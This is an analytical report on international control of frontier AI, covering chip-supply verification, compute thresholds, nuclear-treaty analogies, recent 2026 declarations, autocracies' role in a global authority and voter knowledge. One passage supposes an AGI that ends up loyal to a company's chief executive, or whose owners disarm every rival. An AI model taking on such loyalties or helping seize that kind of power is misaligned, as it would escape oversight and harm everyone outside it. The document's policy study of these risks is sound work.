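Very few companies can make the chips used to train frontier AI models. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the machines for printing the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all the fast memory these chips need. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item under nuclear export controls.

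Inspectors could start at a handful of chip factories. Each chip would get an identity number, and a registry would record every sale. Inspectors would visit data centres and ask to see chips picked at random. If 1 per cent of a country's chips had gone missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, however many chips the country owned. Detecting a loss of 0.1 per cent with the same probability would take a sample of about 3,000.

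Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations lasting 100 days needs about 29,000 chips. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Newer chips do several times as much work, so a developer would need fewer. The runs that Belfield thinks possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts, more than a hundred times as much power. Satellite images and electricity records would reveal a site of that size long before it was finished.

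Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One proposal is to send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to respond in time is probably busy, perhaps with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, which protects trade secrets, but cannot easily distinguish training from answering customers' questions. A chip's user may also be in another country. In November the United States tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centres because Chinese customers could rent computing power there over the internet.

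### What would escape them

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, much smaller organisations could eventually train models with capabilities that at first took 10²⁶ operations to achieve.

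| Years later | Operations needed | H100 chips for a 100-day run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 450 |
| 6 | 2 × 10²³ | 57 |

Some of these gains appear only in very large runs, so the fall is probably smaller than the last rows show. Still, 450 chips would fit in an ordinary building and use less power than many factories.

This affects where to set the threshold. Belfield describes thresholds that rise over time, so that they cover only the few largest models of the day. That makes sense if the danger always comes from the most advanced models, whose capabilities are new and not yet understood. But if the danger is a particular ability, such as helping someone to make a pandemic virus, the threshold would have to fall as methods improve, and inspectors would have to check more and smaller sites every year. The draft treaty's very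 low limit of 16 chips is meant to allow for such improvements. A secret training run on 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But a limit this low would require far more intrusive inspections, covering many universities and ordinary businesses.

Copied models are a worse problem. A trained model consists of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could run it on about 25 H100 chips, although training it may have taken tens of thousands. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs and dishonest employees, while the fifth level is meant to keep out the most capable states. Some developers publish their weights, and no inspector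 could then get them back.

Belfield acknowledges that the approach would be much weaker if computing power stopped driving progress, or if developers could spread a training run over many small sites.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress how different AI is from nuclear technology.

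| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers of key equipment | 6 to 59 for each controlled item | 1 to 3 at many steps |
| Signs of secret work | Radiation and traces of material | Power use and heat, at large sites only |
| Amount of input needed | Stays about the same | Falls as methods improve |
| Making a second copy | Takes as much material as the first | Costs almost nothing |
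| Main developers | Governments | Private companies |
| Civilian uses | Mostly electricity and medicine | Most of the economy |

The comparison with nuclear weapons works well for the training of very large models. In some ways AI chips are easier to control than uranium, which many countries can mine. Mauricio Baker (2023) concluded from the history of arms control that verifying an AI treaty might become no harder than verifying a nuclear one, if governments focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. The comparison works poorly for models that already exist, because a government that steals a model, unlike one that steals a nuclear weapon, can run as many copies as it has chips for. An AI agency could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, perhaps by several years, but probably not prevent it.

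Those years could help if defenders used them, for instance to fix software before attackers had a model that could find its weaknesses. But inspectors could not treat a country as permanently safe once it passed an inspection, whereas the IAEA more or less can when a country has no plutonium or enriched uranium.

RAND's Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union were able to destroy each other, which gave both an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They think a similar bargain on AI is unlikely until the leading powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. American officials believe their country is ahead in AI, as it was in nuclear weapons when the Baruch Plan failed.

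### The September Call and the Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It calls on companies to test models before releasing them and to give independent evaluators enough access. It calls on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses an agreed level of capability.

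The institution in the third demand could convene governments but not stop anyone, so it would be weaker than the IAEA, whose members accept binding inspections. The appeal began with 22 signatures, from leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States and China were missing, as were France, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Russia at first. The Netherlands was the only original signatory among the places that dominate the chip supply chain. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) reports that more than 30 countries had signed by October.

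Macron hosted a second declaration, the Paris Call, on 9 November. Companies that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists nine governments, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta and China did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign either, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

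CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks strong, enforceable commitments, and the text supports this criticism. It sets no common limit on risk and no penalty. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and the signatories agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with reporting incidents. The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is more definite, but the declaration assigns no outsider to check them.

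### The United States and China

The American government opposes any global authority over AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejected attempts to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the Department of Justice would watch the technology instead. Secretary-General António Guterres had called on the same occasion for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, comparing the need to that of the Cold War, when rivals accepted that they had to manage a shared danger. The next day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation and common testing standards.

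China presents itself as the champion of global governance. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding members including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). It had 38 members by November, when China became the first to approve the founding agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Guterres attended the signing, although the body is outside the UN system (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Governments can join the organisation and also sign the September Call, as Kazakhstan has done.

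The organisation says it aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and its work so far centres on partnerships and training for poorer countries. Nothing announced so far would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre. China therefore gives up little by supporting global rules as long as the United States blocks anything stronger, and nobody knows how far China would go if the United States changed its position. Chinese experts also object to the chip controls on which several of the proposals depend. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, argues that such controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and make countries less willing to cooperate on safety.

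The United States and China have made more progress with each other than through the UN. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI in November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). According to Bessent, the two nevertheless agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Outsiders could hardly verify compliance, since a missile looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target.

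The incident channel may be the more useful of the two agreements. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Each side could detect the other's tests from a distance, but a limit on AI training would need inspectors on the ground, or at least a shared registry of chips, and neither government has proposed one.

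### A network instead of an overseer

Komaitis supports most of the September Call but doubts that AI needs a new central institution. His model is internet security. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, governments and companies set up many separate response teams, with no single body in charge. From 1990, a forum called FIRST helped these teams share what they learned. AI testing institutes could work the same way, each examining models for the risks that matter in its own country. A laboratory in Nairobi might notice dangers in local languages that one in California would miss. Common standards would let each institute reproduce the others' results.

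A network of institutes can grow one country at a time, and if one institute makes a mistake or comes under a company's influence, others can contradict it. It also gives nobody the power to oppress anyone, so it does well on the test of correction. It works best against accidents and careless design, because companies usually want to hear about faults that would embarrass them later.

But a network of institutes cannot stop a determined state. Institutes can test only the models they receive. If a government trained a forbidden model at a military site, no institute would see it, and one that found out could only publish a warning. On the internet, similarly, response teams share information about attacks by foreign intelligence services and help repair the damage, but the attacks continue. Komaitis himself notes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and concentration makes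 central control more practical.

For now, choosing a network over a central overseer gives up little, because an overseer without the United States and China as members could not stop either country. The network would also develop tests that any later treaty would need. Governments cannot agree to act when a model crosses a dangerous threshold until they have a test for it that American and Chinese scientists both trust.

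## Autocracies as members of a global authority

A world authority open to every country would have many autocracies among its members. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with about 74 per cent of the world's people living in the autocracies. The figures come from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that scores countries using the judgments of thousands of experts. V-Dem calls a country an autocracy if it has no multiparty elections for its government or if those elections fall well short of free and fair, so the category includes both North Korea and India.

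The share of people living in autocracies has risen from 50 per cent in 2005 to 74 per cent. India accounts for roughly 18 of those 24 points, but the trend extends well beyond India. V-Dem finds 44 countries becoming less democratic and 18 becoming more so, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. The United States is one of the 44. V-Dem still classes it as a democracy, but no longer as a liberal one, because Congress and other checks restrain the president much less than before.

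Some scholars doubt that democracy has declined so much. Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) looked at indicators that need little expert judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

### How many votes autocracies would have

The influence of autocracies in a world authority depends heavily on the voting rule. Based on V-Dem's list, adjusted to match UN membership, 88 of the UN's 193 members are autocracies. The number could be from about 81 to 101, because 20 members are close to the dividing line between autocracy and democracy. The adjustment removes seven places that are not UN members, such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, and adds 21 small states that V-Dem omits. Most of these are democracies, but Brunei is an absolute monarchy.

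The table divides population and national income by V-Dem's categories, using the International Monetary Fund's income estimates for 2026. The last column shows how much the results depend on India, which some other indices class as a flawed democracy.

| Voting rule | Autocracies' share of votes | Share if India counts as a democracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One state, one vote | 46% | 45% |
| One person, one vote | 74% | 56% |
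| By income, at market exchange rates | 36% | 32% |
| By income, adjusted for local prices | 52% | 43% |

Equal votes for states, which people often blame for the power of dictators at the UN, would give autocracies fewer votes than equal votes for people. Weighting votes by income at market exchange rates favours democracies most, but it would give the United States a quarter of all votes. If the United States became an autocracy, the autocratic share would rise from 36 to 61 per cent. According to The Globalist's *The Global Authoritarian Alliance* (2026), autocracies' share of world output also doubled between the 1990s and 2022, to nearly 50 per cent.

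Autocracies do not vote as a bloc. V-Dem's list of autocracies includes rivals such as Russia and Ukraine, and India and Pakistan. Under one person, one vote, the power of autocratic governments would also depend on whether governments or citizens cast the votes. If each government cast votes in proportion to its population, the Chinese Communist Party would control about 17 per cent of the total. If people elected a world parliament directly, Chinese voters might disagree with their government, but it would still run the elections in China.

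### Why closed societies can cheat for longer

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. About two years after signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly developed biological weapons. Its former deputy director, Ken Alibek, said it employed more than 30,000 people at its height.

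In an open country, a secret of that size would be very hard to keep. If each of 30,000 workers had a one in 10,000 chance each year of telling a journalist or legislator, about three would do so every year. Many Biopreparat workers did not know what their work was for, but those who did had no free press or opposition to tell and could not easily leave the country.

When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson found that story plausible in the 1980s. He and his colleagues could not visit the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. They then found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the release.

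Western governments got their first detailed account of Biopreparat in 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts still denied having a biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

Democracies also cheat, but they less often keep it hidden for so long. President Nixon ordered the destruction of American toxin weapons in 1970, but a CIA employee kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison. A Senate committee exposed this in public hearings in 1975, even though the poison was far easier to hide than Biopreparat.

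The treaty's design made the Soviet deception much easier, because the treaty provides for no inspections and sends complaints to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States, a democracy, helped keep inspections out of the treaty. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement on them that governments had been negotiating for six years, partly to protect its own biodefence work and its companies' secrets.

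### Inspection as a threat to the ruler

A dictator has more reason than an elected leader to keep foreign inspectors out, even when he has no weapons to hide, because he may be killed if he looks weak, whereas an elected leader embarrassed by inspectors may lose the next election.

The fear is sometimes justified. In Iraq during the 1990s, the security service that concealed weapons from UN inspectors also guarded Saddam Hussein. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on that service. In December 1998, American and British air strikes had hit his security forces' buildings. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's government has cited Libya as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

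Autocracies have accepted very intrusive inspection where it did not endanger the regime. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Soviet Union let other members inspect its bases there at any time. In 1987 it agreed to scrap all its land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors watched it destroy 1,846 of them, more than twice as many as the United States destroyed.

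A federation with power only over dangerous technology should therefore frighten autocrats less than one that also enforced human rights. But it would be hard to control the technology without also protecting some rights. In the case of the DNA printers, a federal court would have to hear citizens testify against their own government, and the authority would have to protect them from it afterwards, which few autocrats would welcome.

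### How autocracies protect one another

The Globalist lists helping other authoritarians stay in power as one of authoritarian governments' four main aims. *As Democracy Falters Worldwide, Authoritarians are Winning* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations summary of Freedom House's latest survey, describes a rise in organised collaboration among these governments. Maria Debre (2022) used data on regional organisations from 1946 to 2010 to test whether international bodies help autocratic regimes survive. Regimes were more likely to survive if their fellow members were more autocratic, mainly because membership protected them against protest and dissent.

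In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a UN report on China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. By V-Dem's latest classification, 15 of the 19 countries that opposed the debate are autocracies and four are democracies. Somalia, also an autocracy, voted for the debate. Trade and loans probably influenced some of the 19 as much as solidarity with China did. Democracies also protect their allies, as the United States has often done for Israel in the Security Council.

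The voting rule can limit how much autocracies obstruct a global authority. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gives no member a veto, and in 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let its own staff identify attackers. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 to 15. Neither measure would have passed if all the autocracies had voted against it. But Syria's government faced no further penalty from the organisation, because only the Security Council could have ordered one that all UN members had to enforce.

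### Do democracies keep treaties better?

Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff (2002) found that, from 1951 to 1992, pairs of democracies were about four times as likely to make a trade agreement with each other as pairs of autocracies.

The evidence on whether democracies keep agreements better than autocracies is much more mixed. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer (2009) compared 185 countries' climate policies from 1990 to 2004. Democracies made stronger political commitments, but the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous. On military alliances, Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found that between 1816 and 1944 democracies were less likely than other states to break their promises when war came. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) reached the opposite conclusion from data on whether allies joined the fighting. They argued that changes of government make democracies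 less dependable.

Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) tested that explanation on alliances between 1919 and 1989. When a leader with a different base of support took over, autocracies became more likely to abandon an alliance, but democracies did not.

Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019) counted about 200 withdrawals across 493 international organisations since 1945. The main causes were geopolitical, such as disagreement with the other members, while nationalist governments explained much less.

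Barrett's doubt about compliance records applies to all these studies, since a democracy may sign only treaties it expects to keep, whereas some autocracies sign treaties they do not intend to keep. James Vreeland (2008) found that dictatorships with several political parties practised more torture than other dictatorships and were also more likely to join the UN Convention against Torture.

The type of autocracy may matter as much as whether a state is an autocracy or a democracy. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks (2014) found that regimes dominated by one person were substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than other regimes, including other dictatorships. Such rulers have no party or army council able to stop them. Among its autocratic members, a global authority should probably worry more about a ruler like Saddam Hussein than about a government like Singapore's.

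Recent withdrawals from arms agreements are also evidence against a simple division between democracies and autocracies. The United States was the first to abandon the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. In 2025, five European democracies (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they wanted the mines for defence against Russia, which had never joined the treaty.

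### The case for a coalition of democracies

One answer is to start without the autocracies, as the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. Whoever builds it first decides whose instructions it follows. If it then improves very quickly, its owners might be able to disarm every army and stop anyone else from catching up, which would make the project a world government even if nobody had planned one.

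MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that this will happen, only that it is plausible enough to plan for. On that assumption, they would rather have governments in charge than a company, since companies have no experience of governing and an AI might end up loyal to the chief executive. They would rather have several governments than one, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. And they would rather have a coalition of democracies than all countries, for three reasons:

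- The United States is unlikely to give up so much power to the whole world, and pressing it to do so might lead it to go ahead alone.
- Most of the moral variety comes from moving beyond a single ruler. Going from one person to 100 million multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it only by about ten.
- Including everyone might make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries likeliest to join an AGI project, 31 per cent did.

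The most likely members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Votes would be weighted to keep small states from having too much power, and fixed so that no country could gain votes by growing its population. The arrangement would expire after some years, when members would negotiate a new one with the help of better AI. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty. MacAskill and Hadshar hold these views weakly, and do not claim that such a project would be best, all things considered.

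The first reason is strong, because the American government firmly rejects global control of AI. The second is weaker. The eight countries have about 9 per cent of the world's people, and counting in multiples of ten makes leaving out the other 91 per cent look like a small loss. Excluding them may sacrifice little moral variety, but it means going ahead without most people's consent.

MacAskill and Hadshar's survey figures also need care. They give 31 per cent for the likely members alone, but their source, Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), gives the same number as the median across all 24 countries. Their 64 per cent is probably an average weighted by population. If so, India, where 85 per cent approved, accounts for more than half of it, and the average for the other countries would be about 49 per cent.

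Approving of a strong leader is also different from wanting one instead of democracy. When Pew Research Center asked people how to improve their democracy, no more than 1 per cent in any country suggested replacing it. The survey also left out China and Russia, whose governments would be the most important autocratic members.

### Would the members fail one at a time?

In the notes to *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), a forum copy of the same article, MacAskill and Hadshar use a simple model in which any democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian ambitions. If n leaders would have to conspire to turn the coalition into an autocracy, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 per cent for four leaders. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill likewise said that one democracy might well turn authoritarian but that several were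 unlikely to do so together.

The calculation assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, but democracies share financial crises, media and political fashions. Suppose that each leader has a 10 per cent chance of authoritarian ambitions in three quarters of periods, and a 50 per cent chance in the remaining quarter, when times are bad everywhere. The average is still 20 per cent, but it is much more likely that many leaders will have such ambitions at the same time.

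| Leaders who would have to conspire | Independent | Shared bad times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 0.1% |

The difference grows over time. If the chances are redrawn every five years, a coalition that needs four conspirators has a 3 per cent chance of finding them within a century when leaders are independent, and a 27 per cent chance when bad times affect them all at once. This is a good argument for giving the arrangement an expiry date.

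The V-Dem data suggest that failures cluster. A record 50 countries were becoming less democratic at once in 2021. Of the eight likely members, the United States and the United Kingdom are now on Nord and colleagues' list, and South Korea left it only recently, after its president tried and failed to impose martial law in December 2024. Being on the list is far from being a dictatorship, though. American elections remain largely unaffected, and the British decline is mostly in freedom of expression and of the media.

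The value of n matters even more than independence, and it depends on the voting rules. If the eight countries' votes were proportional to income, the United States would have 59 per cent and n would be one. If votes were proportional to population, it would have 45 per cent and would need only one large partner, such as Britain with 9 per cent, to reach a majority. Requiring a two-thirds majority would make a takeover harder, but the United States could then block any attempt to correct its own abuses.

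The model is too pessimistic in one way, because authoritarian leaders would also have to trust one another enough to share power. But a reader of the forum copy suggested that parties might build this trust across borders, since people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. The eight countries' politics could then merge into one contest, whose winner would control everything.

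A coalition would also need a way to deal with a member that stopped being democratic. The European Union admits only democracies, yet V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018. To suspend a member's vote, all the others must agree that it has seriously violated the Union's values, and for years Hungary and Poland each promised to block such a finding against the other. The EU withheld billions of euros from both, which put more pressure on them than the threat of suspension had.

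### What a club would leave outside

A coalition without China and Russia would exclude about half the world's nuclear warheads and roughly a third of its greenhouse gas emissions. China is also the only close competitor to the United States in AI. A climate club could start without the two countries and use tariffs to encourage them to join, but a ban on dangerous pathogens could fail because of a single laboratory outside it.

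The club might also make outsiders more dangerous. Forethought accepts that countries facing the prospect of a world government run by others might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the project. The proposed remedy is to promise them benefits and independence. But a coalition strong enough to disarm everyone could break that promise at any time, and its future leaders might want to. Outsiders would trust the promise more if they kept some way to enforce it, such as their own nuclear deterrent or a share of the computing power, but the coalition would then be less able to stop them from building something dangerous.

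Governments are not yet dividing along these lines. V-Dem classes five of the 20 countries whose leaders first signed the September Call for control of frontier AI, as listed by the President of Finland, as autocracies: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Signing required little of them, but such countries could also accept inspections by an AI agency and receive its warnings of dangerous models, without getting a vote on how the coalition used its own most powerful systems. China would probably want more than that, and it could insist on more because inspectors need its government's permission to enter Chinese data centres.

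## Voter knowledge, short time horizons and the quality of democratic decisions

A world government made up only of democracies could still make bad decisions, because its leaders would answer to voters who knew little about most of what it did. They would also have to win elections on the subjects that voters find hardest to judge. The philosophers Porter and Gibbons point out in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that most existential risks are far off, individually unlikely and hard to understand without technical knowledge.

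### Why voters learn so little

Learning about policy takes time, and a single vote almost never decides an election. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate's victory was worth $10,000 to a voter, that chance was worth a sixtieth of a cent, less than the value of a minute spent reading. Economists call this rational ignorance, because staying uninformed makes sense for each voter even if it harms the country.

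Uninformed voters might do little damage if their mistakes were random. Suppose 99 per cent of a million voters choose by tossing a coin, while the other 10,000 know the issues and favour the better candidate by 60 to 40. The informed voters give that candidate a lead of 2,000 votes. The coin-tossers typically shift that lead by only about 1,000 votes either way, so the better candidate wins about 98 per cent of the time.

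In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan accepts this arithmetic but denies that voters' mistakes are random. If the 990,000 uninformed voters favor the worse candidate by just 51% to 49%, they give that candidate a lead of 19,800 votes, which is enough to win even if every informed voter chooses the other. Caplan thinks voters do lean the wrong way on economics, because they underrate markets and the benefits of dealing with foreigners, confuse prosperity with employment, and believe conditions are worse than they are. A voter loses nothing by holding such beliefs, whereas a business owner who acted on them would lose money.

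Caplan's main evidence is an American survey that put the same questions to 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists. The two groups disagreed in predictable ways. Economists are richer and have safer jobs than most people, but such differences explained less than 20 per cent of the gap, and political ideology explained none of it. More educated members of the public gave answers closer to the economists' on most questions.

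This is good evidence of systematic error if the economists were right, which is easier to accept about tariffs than about some other questions. In a 2006 essay for Cato Unbound, Caplan suspected that the public's errors extend far beyond economics, and mentioned evidence of biased beliefs about toxicology and cancer. But experts disagree widely about dangers such as engineered pandemics or advanced AI, so there is no agreed answer to measure the public's mistakes against. Caplan's remedy is to leave more to markets, which would not help with climate change or pathogens, because markets fail when people can free ride.

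### What a larger electorate would change

In an essay for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that voter ignorance would be more dangerous in a world democracy than in a national one. Many Americans cannot name the three branches of their government, and Somin doubts that they would understand the problems of Africans or Chinese people, or that those people would understand theirs. He also thinks that ignorance would make it easier for a demagogue to take over, and that people could not escape by moving abroad.

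The size of the electorate probably matters less than this suggests. If four billion people voted, each would have perhaps a thirtieth of an American voter's chance of deciding the result. But the American's expected gain of a sixtieth of a cent is already too small to motivate anyone, so reducing it further would change almost nothing. Voters who follow politics from a sense of duty might even care more, since the winner would affect many more people.

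Distance and complexity are better reasons to worry. A voter can see whether the local roads have holes but not whether a laboratory on another continent is safe. Evidence from the European Parliament, the closest working example, supports Somin's argument. After its first direct election in 1979, Karlheinz Reif and Hermann Schmitt argued that people had voted mainly to reward or punish their own national governments, and later research has largely supported this. Only about half of eligible voters took part in 2024. If the same happened in a world federation, its leaders could neglect a dangerous laboratory and keep their seats because voters were judging their national governments instead.

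A federation with few powers would at least give voters less to follow than a national government does. Somin expects such limits to erode, because central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time.

### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

Natural disasters are an unusually clear test of whether voters reward foresight, because the government can spend money before or after they happen. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 across nearly all American counties. For each county, they added up federal spending on relief, federal spending on preparedness, and the damage from natural disasters in the three years before each election. They tested whether the president's party gained votes where spending rose, after allowing for lasting differences between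 counties and for nationwide swings.

Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the president's party's vote share there by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Payments to individuals had this effect, but money for collective needs such as clearing debris did not. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. Presidents have spent in line with these incentives. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

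Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness saves about $15 in later damage. They found that raising preparedness spending by 1 per cent over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.1 per cent. The extra spending was $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million in damage, a saving of $7.37 per dollar within four years. The $15 estimate also includes savings from later terms, which shrink as flood walls age and are discounted because a dollar saved later is worth less than one saved now.

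The margin of error on the estimate behind that figure allows anything from about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average for the projects the government chose, and if the government chose the most urgent ones, further projects would save less. Even $3 for every dollar would be an excellent return, though, and voters gave presidents no credit for it.

Later research has questioned whether voters are indifferent. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021. When they had to choose, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the opposite. Respondents also judged hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending on prevention helped a governor about three times as much as spending on relief. In actual state referendums,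 voters passed 82 per cent of the disaster-prevention measures that legislatures put to them, compared with 75 per cent of all measures from legislatures, although only 11 measures concerned prevention.

Both studies may be right, because Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had spent, whereas most voters never hear about floods that were prevented. If so, the main problem is ignorance rather than irrationality, and politicians make it worse by misjudging what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that American legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. Legislators who believe this have little reason to advertise their preparations.

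Better publicity for disaster prevention may not be enough to make voters reward it. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A disaster reduced a mayor's chance of winning. Towns with official prevention plans suffered less financial harm, but their voters did not reward the mayors for it.

A world government would face an extreme form of this problem. If its inspectors stopped an engineered virus in one city, people everywhere else would see nothing, and many might ask why they were paying for inspectors.

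### When is a majority likely to be right?

The main reply to these worries is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that n people, an odd number, vote on a question with one right answer. Each has the same chance p of being right, and nobody's mistakes depend on anybody else's. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of these terms for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n:

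P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If three voters are each right 51 per cent of the time, the probability that their majority is right is only 51.5 per cent. With thousands of voters it is much higher, because the right answer's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. If each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

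| Number of voters | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 49% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

An electorate of billions would therefore be almost infallible in the middle column and almost always wrong in the last. Porter and Gibbons think voters probably fall below 50 per cent on many important questions, including existential risk. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply in *Jury Theorems* that consistent error is unstable, because people who noticed it could do better by reversing their judgments. But voters may get no warning that they are wrong about a catastrophe that has never happened, whereas they find out they were wrong about inflation when they shop.

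The assumption that voters judge independently fails even more often. If each voter has some chance of copying an opinion leader, and otherwise votes correctly with probability p, the leader's mistakes spread. When the leader is wrong, only voters who ignore the leader and judge correctly are right, so a large electorate can reach the right decision only if the chance of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p). If p is 51 per cent, that limit is about 2 per cent. Above the limit, a very large electorate is right only when the leader is right.

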